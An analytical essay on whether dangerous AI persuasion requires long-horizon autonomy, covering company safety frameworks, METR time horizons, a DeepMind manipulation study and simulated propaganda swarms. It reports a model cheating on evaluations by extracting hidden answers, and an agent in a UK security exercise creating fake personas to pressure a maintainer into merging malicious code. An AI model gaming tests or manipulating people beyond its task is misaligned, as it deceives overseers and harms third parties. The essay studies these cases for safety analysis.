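# Can AI influence become dangerous without long-horizon autonomy?

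## The claim that dangerous persuasion depends on long-horizon autonomy

AI persuasion occurs when text, speech or images from an AI system change what people believe or do. A government might use it to spread propaganda, a fraudster to steal, and an AI with its own aims to get people to act on its behalf. Some argue that persuasion cannot become really dangerous until AI systems can work towards a goal for days or weeks without supervision. If so, a developer that tests its models for this ability has little need to test separately for persuasion.

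A voter might argue with a chatbot about a local ballot measure for ten minutes and end up leaning the other way. But one clever conversation would hardly be enough to make a finance minister stop trusting an adviser of ten years. The persuader would have to find out whom the minister listens to, plant a doubt through one person and have another seem to confirm it, wait for the adviser to make a mistake, abandon any rumour that falls flat, and keep every story consistent with what the minister has already heard.

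The chat about the ballot measure is single-conversation persuasion, in which one exchange with an AI changes a person's beliefs or behaviour, with no follow-up. The effort against the adviser is a sustained campaign, a series of influence attempts over time that serve one goal and that somebody adjusts to results. Long-horizon autonomy is an AI's ability to pursue a goal through many steps over hours, days or longer without a human directing it. The coupling claim holds that dangerous AI influence requires long-horizon autonomy, so the two emerge together and one capability threshold (a level of ability at which a developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards) can cover both.

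### The argument and its two versions

Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this. The wording is a reconstruction and belongs to no single author.

1. Severe harm through influence needs a sustained campaign.
2. A sustained campaign needs planning, adaptation, memory and coordination.
3. Only an AI with long-horizon autonomy can supply these.

It follows that an AI without long-horizon autonomy cannot do severe harm through influence.

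*AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, a scenario on TakeoverBench, a website that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, comes close to making this claim. It describes an AI that uses "communication, social engineering, and long-horizon planning to manipulate outcomes", and it lists the capabilities required. But TakeoverBench presents the scenario as one of many ways a takeover might happen, and claims only that such scenarios become possible once AIs have the listed capabilities. This is much weaker than the claim that dangerous persuasion depends on long-horizon autonomy, because it concerns one extreme outcome and leaves open whether lesser harms need the same abilities, or whether a human could do the planning.

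Premise 1 is quite plausible when the target is powerful. Ministers have staff, rivals and lawyers who push back, and an opinion that changes in one sitting can change back within days. Premise 2 is nearly true by definition. The argument depends mostly on the word "only" in premise 3 and on how bad an outcome must be to count as "severe" in premise 1.

People can also mean two different things by the coupling claim. In the necessity version, AI influence cannot be dangerous without long-horizon autonomy. One clear case of severe harm from AI influence would refute this, provided the AI lacked long-horizon autonomy or didn't use it. In the measurement version, an autonomy test gives adequate warning of persuasion risk.

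Either the necessity version or the measurement version can be true while the other is false. If the necessity version is false, autonomy and persuasiveness may still rise together because developers keep training more capable models, and a test of autonomy would then serve as a rough gauge of persuasion. If the necessity version is true, the tests in use may still measure skill at long programming jobs, in which case they would miss a model that was good at handling people but bad at coding. So refuting the necessity version is not enough to refute the measurement version, which also requires showing that the warning from autonomy tests would come too late or not at all.

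### Three ways around the requirement

The obvious objection to premise 3 is that people can do the planning, as they did in long influence campaigns for centuries before computers. In a human-planned operation, people choose the goals, targets and timing, and AI writes or delivers the material. A defender of premise 3 then has to make a narrower claim, that as long as humans do the planning, the number of competent planners limits the number of campaigns, and AI only speeds up the writing. This claim has some merit, but whether it holds depends on which parts of a campaign take the most time. If most of the hours used to go into writing, translating and answering replies, the same few planners can now run much larger operations.

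A different problem for Premise 1 is that small effects add up across many conversations. If a chatbot talks with five million voters and moves one in a hundred of them in the same direction, it changes 50,000 votes, enough to settle a close election. This takes no campaign against any particular voter, and no conversation has to draw on any other. Copies of one model share the same leanings, so they push voters the same way without coordinating. Premise 1 holds despite this only if such diffuse harm doesn't count as severe, which seems hard to defend in the case of an election.

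A product can also provide continuity through persistent memory, meaning stored notes, files or chat history that let an AI system carry information from one session to the next. A companion app can keep a file on its user, send a greeting every morning and maintain the same personality for a year, while the user keeps the contact going by coming back. According to Premise 3, only an autonomous AI has memory and continuity, but here they come from a database and the user's habit of returning. Premise 2 also looks weaker, because influence may build up over months without any human or machine having planned it.

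How much these routes matter depends on the kind of risk. Misuse, meaning harm done by people using an AI, always involves a human with a goal who can do the planning, so the coupling claim looks weak there. The claim is far more plausible for misalignment, meaning harm from an AI pursuing aims its developers and users did not intend. If an AI's aims include turning the minister against the adviser, and no human shares that aim, the AI has to do the planning itself or trick people into doing it. But training might also leave a model with a slant that nobody intended, and millions of users would meet that slant in separate chats or over months of daily use, without the model carrying out any long plan.

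### Kokotajlo's persuasion tools

The idea that AI persuasion might advance faster than AI autonomy predates ChatGPT. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay subtitled "AI takeover without AGI or agency?" and labelled as speculation, asked what would happen if software for changing minds improved well before artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. None of the tools it describes has to pursue a goal of its own. They include "analyzers" that study audiences and test messages on them, "feeders" such as recommendation algorithms, and chatbots that their owners retrain to push a conclusion. Another tool, the "coach", reads the history of a conversation and tells a human what to try next, but never talks to the target itself.

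Kokotajlo gave several reasons to expect such tools to get stronger. Persuasion does not seem to require general intelligence, language models were improving quickly, and software can learn from millions of conversations, far more than a human persuader has in a lifetime. In one hypothetical example with made-up numbers, the software has found that a certain line of questioning flusters a certain kind of person. If the persuader then responds sympathetically and changes the subject, half of these people go along with a related argument a week later, compared with a tenth otherwise. This is a small sustained campaign, with a delay and a follow-up, but the plan comes from statistics about other people, so no agent has to think ahead about this particular person. If that can work in practice, adaptation does not need autonomy either.

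The harm described in the essay is slow. Political, religious and other ideological movements would use persuasion tools to recruit outsiders and keep their own members. Since some movements would have better tools than others, Kokotajlo expected fewer and stronger ideologies, and a public less able to notice and solve its problems, including the risks of AI. He thought progress would "probably be gradual and slow", defences would improve as well, and the result would be "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one", meaning a moderate loss in society's ability to work out what is true. He expressly rejected the picture of a world driven mad by propaganda machines. Even small gains worried him, and he wrote that a coach that makes a request 30% more likely to succeed would already be "a big deal". He put the chance that the problem matters more than AI alignment at 5%.

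One reader asked why the title included "AI takeover" when the essay seemed to describe either a general risk factor or a means for some humans to gain power over others. Kokotajlo called that part of the title "a mistake in retrospect", but argued that it might fit in a marginal sense if people use a persuasion tool on themselves, the tool determines their aims, and they then supply the planning and strategy. Another reader argued that AI was almost incidental, since anything that changes how people deliberate also changes which values prevail, and that the important question is how good AI becomes at persuasion relative to the other skills that shape the future. Kokotajlo agreed that the essay was more about competition between ideologies than about AI as such.

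The concession about the title removes the takeover, so the essay contradicts the claim that dangerous persuasion requires long-horizon autonomy only if a gradual loss of public reasoning counts as severe harm. Someone who reserves the word "dangerous" for an AI that seizes control could accept the whole essay and still believe that danger requires autonomy. The essay also dates from 2020 and reports no measurements. It shows that persuasion without agency is a coherent idea and could plausibly be bad, but evidence has to come from what happened once the tools existed.

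### How much autonomy AI already has

The coupling claim was most reassuring while AI systems could do little on their own. The usual measure of this autonomy is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to do a large set of tasks and times them, runs each AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours 17 minutes.

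The figures have climbed steeply since. In January 2026 the leader was Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* having forecast 24 hours for the end of the year. By March Cotra, who had since joined METR, already thought that forecast too low, because the next model, Opus 4.6, had reached around 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66). METR was running out of long tasks, and in May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

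*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

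The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the earlier analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

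An AI's ability to complete a software task that takes a working week is weaker evidence about the case of the minister and the adviser than it first appears. A time horizon measures difficulty, and METR warns against reading it as the length of time an AI can act alone. The tasks in METR's standing suite come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no such score. The measure also leaves out volume by design. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task, because anyone could split them up and run them in parallel. By the same reasoning, a million ten-minute chats with voters would count as a ten-minute task, so this kind of autonomy test cannot warn of harm that adds up across conversations.

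Models also perform worse on tasks where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 had still moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

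Data from inside the AI companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts the success rate on delegated tasks of two to four hours at 46%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) calculates that, at 80% reliability, extrapolating from benchmark scores gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times what OpenAI's internal data support, which implies an internal figure of about twelve minutes. Reliability matters a good deal in a covert campaign because one contradictory message can expose it.

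However, a campaign that lasts months may involve little work. Two hours a week for half a year is 52 hours, not far above the working week of software tasks that the best models can now manage. Much of the remaining time is waiting, which requires no work from the AI.

A model can also make a test unreliable by cheating. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent set-up.

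If week-long software tasks count as long-horizon autonomy, the condition in the necessity version of the coupling claim now holds, and "no autonomy, no danger" is no longer a reason to think current models are safe from dangerous persuasion. Under the measurement version, the warning level has been reached, and safeguards against persuasion should follow. If those tasks don't count, because persuading officials is nothing like debugging, then a defender of the claim must accept that the best-known autonomy measure is a poor proxy for persuasion risk. The defender could propose testing autonomy in social settings, over weeks, with people who can become suspicious. Such a test would be worth building, but it would amount to a persuasion test.

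Harm done with a model from 2024 or early 2025 is fairly direct evidence against the version of the claim that says long-horizon autonomy is necessary, because those models could do so little on their own. If the harm involved a late-2026 model, an observer has to check whether the model's autonomy contributed to it.

### Four questions for each case

Four questions bring out what any real case shows about the coupling claim.

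- Who planned? It may have been a person, the AI itself, a group of AI agents coordinating among themselves, or nobody. Writing a thousand posts to order is not planning, however good the posts are.
- What supplied continuity? Candidates are a human operator's notes, persistent memory, a user's daily habit, or the AI's own pursuit of a goal across many steps. If one exchange did all the work, there was no continuity to supply.
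- What effect did anyone measure? The ideal is an effect size, which states how far a treatment moves people relative to a comparison group, in percentage points or standard deviations. Counts of posts and views show activity, and an operation can be large and change no minds.
- Whose aims did it serve? An operator's aims point to misuse, and aims that neither developers nor users intended point to misalignment. Some cases fit neither well, as when a company tunes a chatbot to please its users and they come to depend on it.

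## How company safety frameworks set thresholds for persuasion and autonomy

An AI company's safety framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards each one triggers. A company that believed dangerous persuasion requires autonomy could set a threshold for autonomy and leave persuasion out. OpenAI tracked persuasion from 2023 until April 2025, and Google added a threshold for manipulation five months after OpenAI stopped. Neither company justified its decision by claiming that dangerous persuasion requires autonomy, so the absence of a persuasion threshold is not in itself evidence that a company believes this.

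### OpenAI's persuasion category and its removal

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) tracked four kinds of risk, each on its own scale from "low" to "critical": cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. A model was "low" on persuasion if its output was about as convincing as a poor article, and "medium" if it matched a typical op-ed or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A "high" model would have the influence of a "country-wide change agent", and a "critical" one could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of work, and OpenAI worried that a model could produce any amount of it, up to its own level of skill, at almost no cost.

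The autonomy scale ran from taking single steps on instruction, through chaining actions such as renting a server, to surviving and self-copying with little human help. A model could score high on persuasion without any of these abilities. OpenAI would not release a model that still scored "high" in any one category after safeguards. Each category could block release on its own because abilities in different domains do not necessarily improve at the same rate. That reasoning counts against the measurement version of the coupling claim, that an autonomy test gives adequate warning of persuasion risk. However, the rule was a precaution, and OpenAI described its levels as speculative. OpenAI also expected autonomy to make misuse worse, because an autonomous model could adapt and evade attempts to shut an operation down.

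In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

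In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's explanation that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Thezvi found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". The explanation does not identify which criterion persuasion fails. Persuasion could have been excluded because a stolen election might kill nobody, because opinions shift slowly enough for opponents to respond, or because propaganda is much older than AI. None of these possible reasons involves autonomy. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue.

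The same revision gives a fairly good reason to doubt that OpenAI meant autonomy tests to cover persuasion. OpenAI split up its old autonomy category and kept only AI self-improvement among the tracked risks. Long-range autonomy became a "research category", for risks that OpenAI wants to study further before it sets thresholds. OpenAI would be unlikely to have downgraded both persuasion and long-range autonomy at once if it wanted tests of one to cover the other. The definition of long-range autonomy includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed", which means tricking people into giving access or help. But the deception there is a step towards some other tracked harm, such as a cyberattack, so a model that persuaded a million voters to change their minds would not meet the definition.

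### Google DeepMind's separate level for manipulation

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind announced a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls a "critical capability level" (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" through its interactions with people in high-stakes situations that Google has identified, and if the result is additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google, 2026), published in April 2026, keeps this wording.

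This definition does not include planning, memory or independent action. The "interactions" could be one long chat or a year of daily contact. Google lists the level under misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, so the scenario is a person who exploits the model's skill and can supply the goal and the plan. A model without long-horizon autonomy could therefore reach the level, which contradicts the necessity version of the coupling claim. Google does not argue this point itself. It labels the level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is still early.

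The levels closest to autonomy are in a separate chapter on AI research and misalignment. A model reaches one when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and another when it can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. A third, for "stealth and situational awareness", applies when a model understands its circumstances and evades basic oversight so well that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Automating a research team would surely require long-horizon autonomy, but evading oversight might require much less of it.

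Google's manipulation level covers only misuse by people. If a model manipulated Google's own staff for its own ends, the stealth level might apply, but Google has no separate threshold for manipulation by a misaligned model, which is where the coupling claim is most plausible.

Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for models that reach the manipulation level, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It also merged misalignment, previously a separate exploratory topic, with AI research. The other main change was to add "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set one for weapons and one for stealth, but none for manipulation. The slow, moderate damage to public reasoning that Kokotajlo predicted in 2020 might well be significant without being severe, so it could fall below Google's only manipulation threshold.

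Google recommends stricter security for its AI research levels than for manipulation, reasoning that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the update but criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability. That reliance is a problem for a threshold that depends on "identified high stakes contexts", because Google decides which contexts qualify.

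### What DeepMind's manipulation study found

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. Its nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with 3,749 participants in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes these evaluations as the foundation for how the company tests its models for manipulation.

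Participants rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100, learned more about it, rated it again, and then had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus. They did the learning in one of three ways:

- In the non-AI baseline, they read cards with one-sided arguments.
- With non-explicit steering, they chatted with a model that had a hidden goal. Its instructions did not call for manipulative tactics, and they told it not to deceive.
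- With explicit steering, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

Each chat lasted at least five exchanges. The researchers measured efficacy, or how much more likely chat participants were to change their beliefs or act than people who read the cards. They also measured propensity, or how often the model used manipulative tactics. Another AI model searched the public policy chats for eight such tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency.

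Explicit steering made the model far more manipulative but not much more effective. With explicit steering, 30.3% of replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% without it. On public policy, both chatbots beat the cards on three of the four outcomes and did not differ significantly from each other. AI had the most effect in finance, where both chatbots got more people to reverse their view and to stake their bonus than the cards did. Explicit steering had an advantage there only in strengthening a view that people already leaned towards. The effects were weakest in health. The explicitly steered chatbot changed more people's choice of supplement than the cards did, but the other chatbot was worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference.

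Some tactics may backfire. Chats with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change, while chats that disparaged other people or groups tended to produce more. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. Still, a company that only counted manipulative phrases in transcripts would learn little about how many minds its model changes. One experiment would not be enough either, since the Indian results differed significantly from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons.

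On the four questions, the researchers chose the goal, a single sitting required no continuity, and the effect was measured against one-sided cards. The experiments therefore show that an AI can shift beliefs and small financial decisions without long-horizon autonomy, but not that it can do severe harm this way. The funds and supplements were fictitious, the bonuses were worth a few dollars, and inflicting real harm would have been unethical. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that people in the finance task may have responded more to the chatbot because conversation helped them engage with the technical details, which has little to do with manipulation. King lists "agentic capabilities" among the things DeepMind will study next, so the company has begun to measure manipulation without waiting for autonomy.

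### European rules and OpenAI's later documents

The European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and exploiting people's vulnerabilities when these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. According to Akbulut and colleagues, both the Act and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that accompanies it define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Such a definition applies whether a person or an AI did the planning, so the EU's approach does not depend on the coupling claim.

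In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the Code and with California's law on frontier AI. The framework brings manipulation back into OpenAI's safety documents, listing harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It describes three tiers of capability for each of the other risks (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control) but sets no threshold for manipulation. The loss-of-control tiers depend on autonomy, and the highest is for a model that outperforms the best human experts and works alone for extended periods. For manipulation, OpenAI says only that its approach is exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

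That preference is reasonable up to a point. The damage from an influence operation depends on its accounts, audience and budget as well as on the model, and a pre-release test examines only the model. If OpenAI is right about this, an autonomy test would give no better warning than a persuasion test, and that counts against the measurement version of the coupling claim. But monitoring detects a campaign only after it has started. It also works best against users who break the rules, and could easily miss a slant in the model's own answers.

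The governance framework did not replace the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two causes, neither of which involves persuasion. OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

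OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, still applied the existing framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the company's safeguards under headings about containment, monitoring, misuse and misalignment, but has no heading for persuasion. OpenAI does not appear to have published the finished rewrite of the framework by early December, so there is no sign yet that it will restore the persuasion category. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October. The Spec sets out how models should behave, including that they should not manipulate users, but it does not measure how capable they are of manipulation.

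Anthropic has also published a separate document to comply with the Californian and European rules, according to the GovAI commentary, and it has committed to publishing reports on its models' risks. Neither step shows whether Anthropic has a threshold for manipulation, and neither is a reason to attribute the coupling claim to the company.

### What each kind of test would miss

A one-session test like DeepMind's can show that a model changes minds within minutes, but it cannot detect influence that takes time to build, as when a user comes to trust a chatbot over several weeks or the chatbot brings up something the user confided a month ago. It may also overstate the danger, because participants give their final answers right after the chat and some may change their minds back the next day. Akbulut and colleagues did not assess AI as a tool for writing propaganda that people then distribute,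 so their results provide little evidence about human-planned operations.

An autonomy test can miss a model's ability to persuade people. A model that loses track of a software project after an hour would score badly on the test, but it could talk someone into a risky investment in far less time.

Using both tests would still leave a gap. Suppose a model is mildly persuasive in a single chat and poor at long tasks, so it stays below both thresholds. Its developer then adds persistent memory and a daily greeting, and ten million people start using it. Its influence on each of them might grow because of features that neither test covered. Google's framework partly covers this case, since the company aims to test models with the kind of software that others are likely to build around them. For manipulation, this would mean turning the memory on and following the same people for weeks, which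 is far more expensive than testing a chat of five exchanges.

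## Groups of autonomous agents and what autonomy adds

The coupling claim looks most convincing when many AI agents do the persuading. A person who runs fake accounts has to write for each one, remember what it has said, watch how people react and improve the messages. This labour accounts for most of a campaign's cost. If agents did all of it, one operator could keep thousands of accounts in conversation with strangers for months. A defender of the coupling claim can then argue that human-run propaganda is mostly a nuisance, and that the serious danger begins when agents can run campaigns without staff.

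### The argument about malicious swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes this danger in detail. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memory, pursue shared objectives while varying their wording, adapt in real time, need minimal human oversight and can work across platforms.

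For comparison, Schroeder and colleagues describe a campaign run by people. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts, targeted American Twitter users. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues don't call this a complete failure, since the agency also wanted to spread distrust. But they think it shows how much cost, slowness and a lack of trial and error limit human-run campaigns.

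A swarm would remove these limits. An account with a memory could join a veterans' forum, chat about pensions for half a year and bring up politics only once people there trust it. Coordinated agents could spread the same story across many communities in different words, which would also make them harder to catch, because detection systems look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike. The agents could then test messages on live audiences, compare the reactions and copy whatever worked. They don't need sleep or salaries, so they could keep doing this indefinitely. The result would be a false consensus, with fifty accounts that seem independent but belong to one operator. This is persuasive because people partly judge what is true or normal by what others seem to think.

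Only parts of this have happened. Language models have shifted firmly held beliefs in the laboratory, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites, apparently so that AI companies' web crawlers will pick them up. None of these is a swarm, and the fleets of thousands of personas, the mass testing and the slow takeover of communities are forecasts, mostly worded with "could" or "may". Schroeder and colleagues call the routes from swarms to democratic harm "conditional claims".

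Testing which messages persuade people is probably hard for a swarm, because it can count likes and replies but can't see beliefs. A post that enrages people may get thousands of replies without persuading anyone. Small differences also take a lot of data to detect. By the usual statistical standards, telling a message that persuades 51% of readers from one that persuades 50% takes about 39,000 readers per message. Live testing would therefore quickly make a swarm better at getting attention, but only slowly, if at all, better at changing minds.

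A person also still directs a swarm of this kind. In the scenario Schroeder and colleagues imagine, "a single adversary" operates thousands of personas, deciding to run the campaign and setting its aim. The agents' autonomy replaces the staff who would otherwise run the personas.

### A simulated campaign with ten operators

The best evidence on coordination comes from a simulation by Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) at the University of Southern California, the University of Naples and other institutions. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* describes a small imitation of Twitter with 50 accounts, all run by Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024. Ten accounts were operators, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other forty played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts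 active around the 2020 US election. Half of these users sympathised with the campaign and half opposed it. Each run lasted 50 rounds, in which the agents saw a feed and could post, comment, re-share or follow.

The researchers varied what the operators knew:

- With a common goal, each operator knew the aim but not which other accounts shared it.
- With teammate awareness, each operator also knew who the other nine were.
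- With collective decision-making, the operators also met every five rounds, reviewed how their posts had done and proposed tactics. A separate agent merged the proposals into a list of five for everyone to follow.

| Measure | Common goal | Teammate awareness | Collective decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
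| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Average size of the cascade an operator's post set off | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that merely knowing one's teammates produces nearly as much coordination as explicit planning. That is true of how closely the operators stuck together, but less true of how far the campaign spread. Knowing teammates accounted for about 60% of the total gain in re-shares and about 40% of the gain in hashtag use, and planning added the rest. Chance may explain some of these differences, because the researchers ran each condition only three times and the hashtag's share in the common-goal runs had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, more than the whole gap between the conditions.

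The word "merely" is also a problem, because the names alone may not explain the whole effect. The paper's main text states that the operators received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but its appendix describes the teammate-awareness prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination".

In the common-goal condition, operators gave 82% of their re-shares to teammates, even though they had no information about who their teammates were and teammates made up only 9 of the 49 other accounts. Ten copies of one model with the same instructions write similar posts and choose similar posts to re-share, so they promote one another without planning to.

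No human saw any of this. The audience was Llama 3.3 playing Twitter users, and an account "adopted" the hashtag when the model wrote or re-shared a post containing it. Orlando and colleagues point out that this need not mean agreement. A language model may repeat a phrase from its feed far more readily than a person would. *IO Factory* (2026), which describes a newer simulator for influence campaigns, notes that earlier work with simulated participants has shown limits as well as promise. Even with this audience, better-organised operators got more re-shares but did not reach a more diverse set of users, so planning did little to fix the narrow reach seen in 2016, when a small minority saw most of the propaganda.

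Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, put the result more strongly in USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026): "this is not a future threat: It's already technically possible". This is a fair claim about coordination, but the simulation is no evidence that such a campaign would change a voter's mind.

The simulation is some evidence against the coupling claim. Llama 3.3 belongs to a generation of models that could do little extended work alone, and here it acted one round at a time while the simulation software stored its memories and fed back the results. Yet the operators coordinated and, when they had the chance, revised their tactics. Coordination is one reason a sustained campaign is supposed to need long-horizon autonomy, but models seem to become capable of simple forms of it much earlier.

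### Fake accounts in a British security test

In July 2026 a model tried to manipulate a real person, though no human had planned it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the test. It then invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

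AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those runs involved Mythos 5, out of 43 with that model. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Although nobody had set them up as a team, agents in later runs found and used what that agent had left behind.

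The conditions were unusual. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved this way even with the correct instructions. No one had told the model to deceive anybody or told it not to, because AISI had thought a prohibition unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

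It is less clear what the model thought it was doing. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. In *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, Constantin (2026) reports that newer Anthropic models began the same attack far less often in replays.

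This incident is evidence for a link between autonomy and dangerous influence. People had set the final goal, but the model came up with the manipulation itself, as a step towards a goal it was pursuing over many actions. A chatbot that only answers questions would have had no reason to do this. However, the incident provides little evidence about persuasion, and the model was clearly better at acting autonomously than at influencing people. The only measured outcome is a refusal, and the pressure was on a single decision over a few days at most, which is far from turning a minister against an adviser.

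### Why people may stay involved in Mali and Ethiopia

Three months after the incident, a paper with the same lead author as the *Science* article made more cautious predictions about the near future. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. They expect hybrid operations to come first and consider them the most immediate concern.

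The paper sorts AI-enabled influence into four levels. At the first, people use AI to write, translate or vary messages. At the second, people still largely direct networks of synthetic personas. At the third, agents adapt messages and targets with less supervision. At the fourth, which the paper treats as speculative, swarms revise their own intermediate goals. The levels measure autonomy, so a government-backed campaign at the first level could still do more damage than one at the third.

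Ethiopia shows how this might happen. The government already has an organised "media army" and paid activists, influencers and supporters abroad. During the civil war of 2020 to 2022, it and its supporters used Twitter to build support for the war and resist foreign pressure. More recently, AI-generated images, video, synthetic voices and music have promoted the country's ambition to regain access to the Red Sea, and former officials and pro-government accounts have spread some of this material. The organisation could already divide up work, choose audiences and respond to events before it used AI. In Mali, no single actor has comparable control. The army, armed groups, foreign governments and contractors compete for attention, and a newcomer with cheap AI tools might easily blend in.

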